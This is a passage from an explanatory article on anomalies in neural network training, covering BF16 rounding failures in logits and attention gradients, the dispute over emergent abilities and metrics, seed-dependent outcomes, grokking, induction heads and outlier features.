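The probabilities stay the same, and so does the gradient that flows back into the rest of the network.

In BF16 the drift does matter, because the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as their magnitude grows. Just above 1,024, the gap is 8. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73. If both drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024, and BF16 rounds both to −1,024. The model then gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Subtracting the largest logit before softmax doesn't help, because rounding has already removed the difference between the two.

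To measure the rounding error in the logits during training, Chen and colleagues recomputed them in FP32 from the same activations. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. In the runs with an FP32 output layer, the logits also grew very large, but training stayed stable. This is the strongest evidence that logit growth caused the failures through rounding error.

It also suggests why three different remedies work. *Z-loss* adds a penalty to the loss when the logits stray too far from zero. *μ-centering* subtracts the average output weights after every step. The third, which Chen and colleagues propose, trains the output layer by gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, so the updates still add up to zero. All three keep the logits in a range where BF16 can represent their differences, and all three prevented the failures in all five seeds. Each adds less overhead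 than computing the output layer in FP32, although the model learned noticeably less well with the third when the whole output layer was in BF16.

Softmax collapse also contributes to the failures but doesn't fully explain them. Chen and colleagues tried the corrected formula from Barron and colleagues at a learning rate of 0.1. With the output layer entirely in BF16, all five runs still failed, though later. With the output layer's weights stored in FP32, none of the five runs failed before training ended, but their logits and rounding errors kept growing.

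These learning rates are again much higher than usual. The common setup, with weights in FP32 and multiplication in BF16, had no failures at learning rates of 0.01 or below. The experiments show that rounding can turn a harmless drift into a failure, but not how often this happens at ordinary settings. Short trial runs could also miss the problem, because models trained on only 4 billion tokens finished before their loss began to rise.

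### Wrong gradients behind a normal loss

In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a rounding error in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention on GPUs. They trained a language model with 450 million weights on 50 billion tokens. The run looked healthy for the first 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold. The final loss was 0.2 higher than in an otherwise identical run that computed attention in FP32.

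To find the source, they froze the model after 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the backward pass through attention in FP32 in two of its 24 layers. The forward pass and the loss stayed identical to the last bit, but the gradient norm fell by a factor of more than 100, so almost all of the original gradient had been rounding error. Both calculations used the same weights and text, so the comparison doesn't depend on how another full run would have turned out.

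Part of the error came from a known shortcut in the forward pass. Correcting it stopped the blow-up, but the query gradients in the affected layers were still typically wrong by about twice their own size. The attention logits in these layers grew to tens of thousands, compared with less than 10 in the FP32 run. The faulty gradients caused this growth, which engineers usually attribute to the model or the optimizer.

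The remaining error again comes from a sum that should be zero. To compute a query's gradient, the program multiplies each key by the gradient of its attention logit and adds up the results. The logit gradients add up to zero, so anything that all the keys have in common cancels out. The researchers give an example with four keys whose logit gradients are:

1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024, 0

Near 1 the gap between BF16 numbers is 8/1024, so the first value rounds to 1 and the sum becomes −3/1024. If every key has 65,536 as its first entry, and the program scales the result by 1/8, the first entry of the query's gradient comes out as:

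−(3/1024) × 65,536 × 1/8 = −24

The correct value is 0. The error grows with the part the keys share, and the keys in the affected layers become large late in training.

The group's fix makes the sum zero again after rounding. It cut the typical error in the query gradients from 219 per cent to 0.34 per cent, and the model reached the same final loss as with FP32 attention. Training steps took 4.7 per cent longer, compared with 33 per cent for an optimised FP32 version. So far the group has tested the fix on one model size and one type of GPU.

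The researchers also recommend checking such sums directly, using the rounded numbers that a program actually multiplies. This could reveal an error that doesn't show in the loss curve. After 23.1 billion tokens, the original run still looked healthy, but the error in one layer's query gradients was already more than four times the size of the gradients themselves.

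## Checking whether the choice of metric creates a sudden jump

Some anomalies appear only after training, when researchers turn a model's answers into a score. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The score stays near chance until models reach a certain size and then rises well above chance, so researchers could not have predicted the improvement by extending the trend from smaller models.

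One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, and scores began to climb only at 13 billion weights. Scores for Google's LaMDA models stayed similarly low until 68 billion. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) quote another early study, in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 per cent with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion.

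A flat curve could also mislead researchers. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. PaLM, which had a similar design but was larger, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance on the same test.

### How a metric turns steady progress into a jump

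In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that the jumps may come from the scoring. Many tests use *exact match*, which gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, then:

whole-answer accuracy ≈ p^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

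For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures give very different impressions of the same progress:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A model that gets half the tokens right completes only one ten-token answer in 1,024. A researcher would need about 3,070 questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, so on a test of a few hundred questions the model would probably seem unable to do the task.

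To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows. With positive constants a and c, this gives:

loss per token = (c/N)^a

p = e^(−loss)

whole-answer accuracy ≈ e^(−L × loss)

These formulas all change smoothly, but for long answers the last one stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply. Multiple-choice scoring distorts progress in another way, because the score on a question changes from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than the strongest wrong one, even if the probabilities have moved only slightly.

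Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's mistakes tend to fall in the same answers, it will get more whole answers right than p^L predicts.

### Tests on real and invented jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. They gave the models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems and scored the same outputs in two ways. Exact match produced a jump on the longer answers. *Token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, improved gradually. With more test problems, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

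They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which Wei had marked emergent abilities by hand. These abilities appeared under only four of the 39 main metrics, and more than 92 per cent of them appeared under just two, exact match and picking the right option. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other tests used the same two metrics. A few curves would also probably jump by chance, because about 220 tests, 40 metrics per test and ten model families give some 88,000 possible curves.

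The researchers also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar jump in handwritten character recognition by giving credit only when a network labelled several images in a row correctly.

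These invented cases prove that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that a metric produced any particular published jump. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. But the paper allows that language models may have emergent abilities.

The evidence from GPT-3 is also limited. The largest of the four models had 26 times as many weights as the next, so the data can't show how performance changed between those two sizes. Berti and colleagues add that the charts with extra test problems use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent looks small.

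They also doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. An answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit, so it scores almost as well as the correct answer, but it is off by 7,000. Someone who needs correct sums cares about exact match. In the table above, the share of usable answers rises from 35 to 90 per cent as accuracy per token goes from 0.90 to 0.99. Schaeffer's explanation would make such a gain easier to predict, but the gain would matter just as much to the user.

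### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem with exact match. They tried metrics that give partial credit on three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, and the jumps remained. They also measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks. The loss fell even at model sizes where accuracy was still at chance, which supports Schaeffer's explanation. On the three of these tasks that required written answers, however, the loss curve also bent at the size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

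Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, about every 43 billion tokens of training. On all 12 tests, models of different sizes scored about the same when their losses were the same.

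On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two school mathematics tests and two multiple-choice exams (the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. The threshold on the exams remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. They did not report a similar check for the mathematics tests, which were scored by exact match.

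Their results also show how a continuous metric can mislead. The *Brier score* adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the right ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Suppose that each of four options is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, so its average is 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores:

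(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The second score is half the first, although neither model answers the questions better than chance. Du and colleagues therefore counted only scores below 0.75 as progress, and their models scored that low only after the loss had fallen below the threshold.

Du and colleagues suspect the same problem in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of LaMDA, in which the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks shown.

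Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, after which scores climbed gradually. This is a weaker finding than a sudden jump, but it fits their definition, which requires only that an ability be absent at higher losses and present at lower ones. Their loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and how the tokenizer divides it.

Models with the same loss can differ in ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who further trained a 7-billion-parameter model to teach it Basque. They trained one version only on Basque text and another on a mix containing 20 per cent English. Both became equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the second improved sharply on multiple-choice tests, gaining eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The version trained without English had quickly lost its ability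 to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

Some jumps appear in the loss itself. According to the same survey, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of the facts even after seeing each one thousands of times. The loss on unseen text showed the same thresholds. Gu and colleagues attribute them to limited capacity, which a model uses first for whatever reduces its loss the most. The model learns the biographies once it has capacity to spare, or once they are common enough that learning them reduces the loss more than other uses of that capacity would.

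### When the outcome depends on the seed

Nearly all the curves in this dispute have one run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with 200 seeds at every size for an addition task and 250 for a counting task. For addition, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. For counting, they learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. The researchers varied the number of layers and their width separately.

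At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly failed on the longer problems and one that mostly succeeded. On addition, the most common result jumped sharply at a certain size. The average accuracy, the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs rose gradually, apart from a sudden change between two and three layers.

A simple example shows how a gradual change in the chance of success can produce an abrupt curve. Suppose that failed runs score 5 per cent and successful ones 90 per cent, and that the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes:

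| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average score over many seeds | 13.5 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 64.5 | 81.5 |
| One possible set of single runs | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Another possible set | 5 | 90 | 5 | 90 | 90 |

With one run per size, a researcher would have a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump, and its position would depend on luck. In 41 per cent of cases, the curve would drop back at least once. The difference between failed and successful runs is real, but the apparent threshold is partly due to chance.

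Repeating the whole series with one fixed seed does not help, because the same seed gives unrelated initial weights to models of different sizes. Zhao and colleagues found that scores on the counting task jumped abruptly with model size under one seed and rose almost in a straight line under another.

Addition also had a more definite threshold. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, and a cluster of successes appeared suddenly once the models were deep or wide enough. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger still, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate how large a model has to be to learn the task.

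The clusters can even make larger models look worse. As the counting models became wider, their average accuracy fell before it rose again. The successful runs kept improving with width, but the average fell because fewer runs succeeded.

### The same clusters under a continuous measure

Exact match could have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a measure without a cutoff. For each test sequence they took the highest loss on any single token, and then averaged these values:

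error = average over sequences of (highest token loss in the sequence)

They did not average over all the tokens because the many easy tokens would have hidden the rare mistakes. The addition runs still fell into two clusters. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out, but in the clearest case they still formed a visible peak in the distribution.

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the researchers made 80 copies of an already trained model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. In each copy, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with new random ones, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

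When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10 per cent they split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, the chance level for questions with four options. Above 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. A larger model with 1.5 billion weights did so when MMLU made up only 10 per cent of the mixture.

The loss on the MMLU answers was clustered too. Zhao and colleagues checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest one with a single peak. For the 10 per cent mixture, a gap this large would occur less than once in 1,000 times if the true distribution had one peak. The training loss of the 80 copies had a single peak, so the clusters were specific to MMLU. With only 5 per cent of MMLU, the weak copies formed clusters that were visible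 in the loss but not in accuracy.

These copies are a poor substitute for independent runs because they all started with the same lower layers, which probably still held much of what the original model had learned. The experiment shows that relearning a damaged skill can succeed or fail by chance. That skill was mostly answering in the right format. Copies near zero failed to give a valid answer, while many in the higher cluster gave valid answers that were no better than guesses. Full training runs might have more clusters, or none.

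Another experiment by the group avoids the problem of shared layers by training small models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. The models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that all fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", for which only the second rule gives correct English. Models with three layers scored around 70 per cent and formed one cluster. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent and some scored zero, so each larger model was more consistent in the rule it applied, but they did not all learn the same rule.

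### Where the dispute stands

The choice of metric is a good explanation for much of the sharpness of the jumps in exact-match arithmetic scores, but it doesn't explain Gu's thresholds in the loss or Zhao's clusters. For most of the 137 emergent abilities Wei listed, nobody has run enough seeds to tell whether the outcomes cluster.

Large surveys of existing models have not settled the matter. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang compared 1,186 public models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump on any test. But if individual models improve abruptly at different sizes, an average over thousands of them will be smooth, as Zhao's averages over seeds were.

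An average over questions can also hide changes. Wu and Lo, also covered in the survey, grouped MMLU questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, fell and rose again. The overall score looked flat while the two trends cancelled out, then rose sharply once both were rising.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues that emergence matters partly because it is hard to predict. Researchers have made some progress on predicting it. Hu and colleagues let a model try each question repeatedly until it succeeds, which makes very low success rates measurable, but they tested this only on models with up to 2.4 billion weights. Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size. They could use this shift to predict a jump in models trained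 with up to about four times as much computation.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that a curve of scores, whether smooth or abrupt, cannot establish emergence. They want evidence that the network's internal organisation has changed in a way that explains the new ability without reference to individual weights. This standard is stricter than Wei's definition, and Berti and colleagues note that few of the listed abilities have been tested against it.

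### The checks in order

Researchers change the metric first because doing so takes very little work if the model's outputs are still available. They rescore the outputs with partial credit, or with the probability of the right answer, and work out what score guessing would get. If the jump turns into a gradual rise above that level, exact-match scoring probably made it look sudden. If smaller models score exactly zero, testing them on more questions may show that they sometimes succeed.

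The next step is to train with more seeds on both sides of the jump and plot every run separately, since an average would hide any clusters. Three runs can easily miss a cluster. If half of all runs succeed, three runs will all land in the same cluster a quarter of the time, while five will do so about 6 per cent of the time. For a model too large to train more than once, a researcher can look for clusters in smaller versions, though their chance of success may be very different.

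Training models of intermediate sizes then shows how wide the jump is. Between GPT-3's versions with 6.7 and 175 billion weights, a researcher could train models with about 13, 25, 47 and 91 billion. A steady rise would be spread over these sizes, while a true threshold would appear as a jump between two adjacent ones. If runs of the same size tend to score either high or low, single runs will scatter between the two, and only training with more seeds at each size will reveal the pattern.

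Finally, the researcher plots scores against loss, using checkpoints from models trained on the same text, tokenized the same way. If models of different sizes begin to improve at the same loss, size itself is not the cause, and a smaller model trained for longer may acquire the ability too. The researcher can then also use the checkpoints from each run to trace how the ability developed.

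## Explaining delayed and abrupt learning inside a single run

Researchers discovered grokking because somebody at OpenAI forgot to stop a training run, though two journalistic accounts differ in the details. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* reports that a team member went on holiday and left one network learning addition modulo 97, and automatic tests alerted the others when it began to get unseen sums right. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally let several experiments on adding two numbers run for days instead of hours. Both may describe the same event, since Quanta doesn't name the team member.

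Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) then confirmed the accidental finding with planned experiments. In *Grokking*, they trained a small network with about 400,000 weights on division modulo 97. Every number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible questions and fitted them almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect.

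The group tried 12 operations, usually with three seeds per setting, and found that the delay depended on the amount of data. In one task, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the questions, removing another 1 per cent lengthened the median time to success by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen questions rose roughly together. The network never succeeded on one operation, x³ + xy² + y, within the time allowed, even when it saw 95 per cent of the answers. Grokking was therefore repeatable under known conditions, but nobody could yet say what the network had learned or why it took so long.

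### How a network adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer network adds modulo 113. Adding modulo a number means dividing the sum by that number and keeping the remainder. A clock face works modulo 12, so 11 + 2 = 1.

A smaller example is 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. Place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72° apart. The number 3 is then at an angle A of 216°, and 4 is at an angle B of 288°. The network represents each position by its cosine and sine:

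| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 4 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |

It then combines them using two standard trigonometric identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B ≈ −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B ≈ −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588 (allowing for rounding)

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is the position of 2. The network doesn't have to work out a remainder, because going past 360° leads back to the start of the circle. Finally, it scores each possible answer, at angle C, by cos(A + B − C):

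| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

On a single circle, neighbouring numbers modulo 113 are only about 3.2° apart, so the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, each with its own *frequency* k, which places the number a at an angle of 360° × ka/113. Nanda's network relied on five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores lower on others. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the best wrong one about 2.6.

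A sum of these waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. A good fit can still be misleading, because some networks solve the same task by a different method, the *pizza* algorithm, which uses the line halfway between the two numbers' directions. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the formula for either method explains 81 per cent of the variation in artificial outputs generated by the other.

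Ablation gives stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies, it improved slightly. Berti and colleagues propose checking whether a simple circuit tracks an emergent ability and whether interfering with that circuit changes the ability. Nanda's network meets both conditions, but not every network that groks works the same way. According to Quanta Magazine, a team at MIT found that only about 40 per cent of the algorithms in its networks were versions of two known methods, and the team could not decipher the rest.

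### Hidden progress before the jump

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back and look for them at earlier points in training. They used two measures:

restricted loss = loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits

excluded loss = loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed

If the network has memorised its examples, removing a few frequencies should do little harm, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies. If it calculates the answers on circles, the same removal should do great harm. The measures changed in three phases, shown here in *epochs* (passes through the training data):

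| Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High | Memorising |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Begins to fall | Building the circuit for addition |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling | Losing the memorised answers |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary loss curves were flat while the network gradually changed its method. The sudden improvement came only when weight decay removed what the network had memorised. Researchers use the term *hidden progress measures* for quantities that change gradually before a visible jump and measure something that causes it. The two used here can't forecast a jump, because computing them requires the key frequencies of the finished network.

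The circuit explains how the network adds but does not, by itself, explain why the network learns to add late in training. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found the same kind of wave patterns in a network that grokked and in one that learned steadily. Nanda and colleagues attribute the delay to weight decay, which slowly favours the addition circuit because the circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint.

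That can't be the only cause, because Power's million-step run had no weight decay, and Prieto and colleagues also got networks to grok without it after preventing softmax collapse. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve mathematically. In that model, the delay depends jointly on the initial weights, the strength of the pattern, the amount of data and any weight decay.

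### A bump in the loss curve

Language models show a different kind of abrupt learning early in training, when the loss briefly falls faster and leaves a small bump in the curve. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked the bump to particular *attention heads*. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head separately determines which earlier tokens to draw on.

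An *induction head* continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely the next time A appears. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token information about the token before it. The induction head uses this information to find a token that followed an earlier A, then raises that token's logit. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became better during the bump at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

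Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token from its loss on the 50th. In models of many sizes, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. The timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the rise, since both changes might result from the model learning to pass information between layers, which would also make other mechanisms possible.

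The researchers therefore changed the design of the network. Models with only one layer can't normally form induction heads, and they had no bump. In the new design, each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, using a learned share s between 0 and 1:

new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1)

This change performs the function of the earlier head. With it, one-layer models learned to use earlier text much better, and models with two or more layers did so sooner. The researchers also removed heads from trained models. In small models consisting only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all the benefit from earlier text.

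| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models, up to 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and ability appear together | Correlational | Correlational | Correlational, with few checkpoints per run |
| Changing the design moves both | Causal | Causal | Weak |
| Removing the heads | Causal, for nearly all of the ability | Causal, but only suggestive about how much of it | Not tested |

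The evidence was weaker for large models mainly because nobody had tested them by removing attention heads. Some had only about 15 checkpoints, so two changes could seem simultaneous when they were not. Feed-forward blocks also complicate ablation, because removing a head changes what those blocks compute from its output.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later removed attention heads from 12 models with up to 7 billion weights to compare induction heads with *function vector heads*, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Some heads do both jobs, so Yin and Steinhardt spared the strongest 2 per cent of function vector heads when they removed induction heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this impaired learning a task from examples no more than removing random heads did.

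Much of the disagreement comes from the metric, because the two groups used "in-context learning" for different abilities. On Olsson's measure, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads, so induction may help a model learn a task even if the finished model no longer depends on it.

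A head can also be active without being important. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added copying exercises to the training text of models with up to a billion weights. The exercises increased the activity of induction heads but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most relative harm to models trained without the exercises.

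### Grokking beyond small arithmetic tasks

Researchers can produce grokking in many other settings if they choose the conditions, but this doesn't show that it happens in ordinary training. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The paper explains grokking by the overall size of the weights: a network can fit its training examples with large weights, but it does well on new examples only when its weights are neither too large nor too small. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking even in linear regression.

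Van den Beemt and colleagues tested one apparent extension, the delayed robustness of image classifiers, and it did not hold up. *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that Humayun's group had also seen grokking in a language model, using slightly altered text from Shakespeare.

Training for longer doesn't always lead to generalization. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a single arithmetic run of 1.5 million iterations in which the model never got any of 40 unseen combinations right. That result doesn't show that a longer run, or one with more weight decay, would also fail. A delayed jump can also occur without the expected circuit, a case that *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) calls "fake grokking".

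The largest model in which researchers have reported grokking is OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined ten checkpoints from its main training run. The paper counted a training text as memorised once the loss on it became low and stayed low, and measured generalisation by benchmark answers after brief fine-tuning. It found no overall jump in generalisation. But when it matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, the answers improved well after the loss on those texts had settled.

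This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the answers became reliably correct, so each group was bound to show a rise at about that point. The length of the delay is more informative, but it depends on how they matched questions with texts. The model also saw most texts only about once, so a low loss does not necessarily mean it had memorised them.

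Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that fine-tuning may have affected the results of the OLMoE study, and that the study had no separate set of unseen examples. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text and tested whether each model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They separated examples whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase did not.

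The models generally reached 80 per cent accuracy on the first group sooner. In at least two of three seeds, the delay in the 60-million-weight model was longer than random splits would usually produce for five of the six kinds of grammar that qualified for the test. But phrases that appear in web text probably also contain more common words, which could explain the delay, and the comparison with random splits doesn't rule this out. The experiment shows that the models learned familiar phrases first, but not that they had finished memorising before they began to generalise.

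*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that the numerical findings from grokking experiments carry over to large language models. It does cite two studies, one on grammar and one on recalling facts, in which an internal mechanism formed before the corresponding ability improved.

### What a mechanism adds to replication

Replication shows that an effect returns under the same conditions, but a mechanism should also let researchers predict which changes will make it appear, vanish or move. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) treats grokking as a race between memorising and learning the general rule, in which a delay should occur only if memorising is faster. To test this, Song and Ye measured how long networks of different sizes took to memorise random answers and to master division modulo a prime number.

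Larger networks memorised faster, which explains why small ones often mastered division without any delay. Song and Ye fitted formulas to results for primes up to 139 and predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten seeds. Their estimates of the size at which grokking begins were less accurate and consistently erred in the same direction.

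Researchers can also predict when a model will lose an ability. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". By step 925 it matched the pronoun to the girl's name 94 per cent of the time. By step 3,500 it almost never did, because it had come to prefer "he" in general, and the loss curve showed no sign of the change. Before seeing the results, Li and Sreedhar had predicted that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough. The rule survived in all nine runs on simple stories, where examples of it were common.

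They then replaced "she" with "he" after girls' names in the stories, and the rule disappeared in all three runs. Adding supporting examples to the web text did not save it there, even at far higher frequencies than in the stories. The frequency of supporting examples therefore can't be the whole mechanism, although it does predict which rules a model will lose under ordinary training.

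## Finding out what unexplained activations do

Researchers noticed grokking and induction heads because something changed suddenly during training. Other anomalies are visible only inside a trained network, such as a handful of activations thousands of times larger than the rest. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers worked out what one family of these activations does. They confirmed that the activations occur in many models, located the part of the network that produces them, changed them in trained models, and finally trained new models without them.

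### Outlier features

A language model keeps a long list of activations for each token, and every layer adds its output to that list. This running total is the *residual stream*, and each position in the list is a *channel*.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, came across unusually large channels while trying to fit models into less memory. They wanted to store 16-bit numbers as whole numbers from −127 to 127, which need only 8 bits. A common method scales each value x by the largest magnitude in its group and rounds the result:

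stored value = round(127 × x / largest magnitude)

If the largest magnitude is 2, a value of 0.2 becomes 13. If the group also contains a value of 60, the same 0.2 becomes 0 and its information is lost.

This method failed badly on large models. Compression raised the perplexity of a model with 13 billion weights from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than the 14.59 of a compressed model half its size. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

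The cause was a few channels, now known as *outlier features*, that held large values for many tokens. Dettmers and colleagues counted a channel as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6 per cent of the tokens. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion weights, the share of affected layers rose from 65 to 100 per cent, though the rise looked smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of model size.

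The researchers checked models trained with three different software packages to rule out a software bug. They then set the outlier features, which occupied at most seven channels, to zero. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent when they removed seven random channels. They therefore kept the outlier features in 16 bits and compressed everything else, which brought the 13-billion-weight model's perplexity back to 12.45. This solved the memory problem but did not explain what the features were for.

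### Why the large values sit in single channels

In theory, no channel of the residual stream should be special. Layers read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so if one rotated its coordinates and adjusted the matrices to match, the network would compute the same thing. Training should therefore tend to spread a large feature over many channels. With 1,280 channels, a feature of size 60 would typically contribute about 60/√1280, or 1.7, to each.

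Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for what was breaking this symmetry in a model with 200 million weights. They first replaced the normalization layers with a version that treats all directions alike, but the outliers remained. They then rotated the coordinates of a trained model. If the outliers helped the model avoid rounding errors, its loss should have risen noticeably, but it changed by less than it varies between random seeds.

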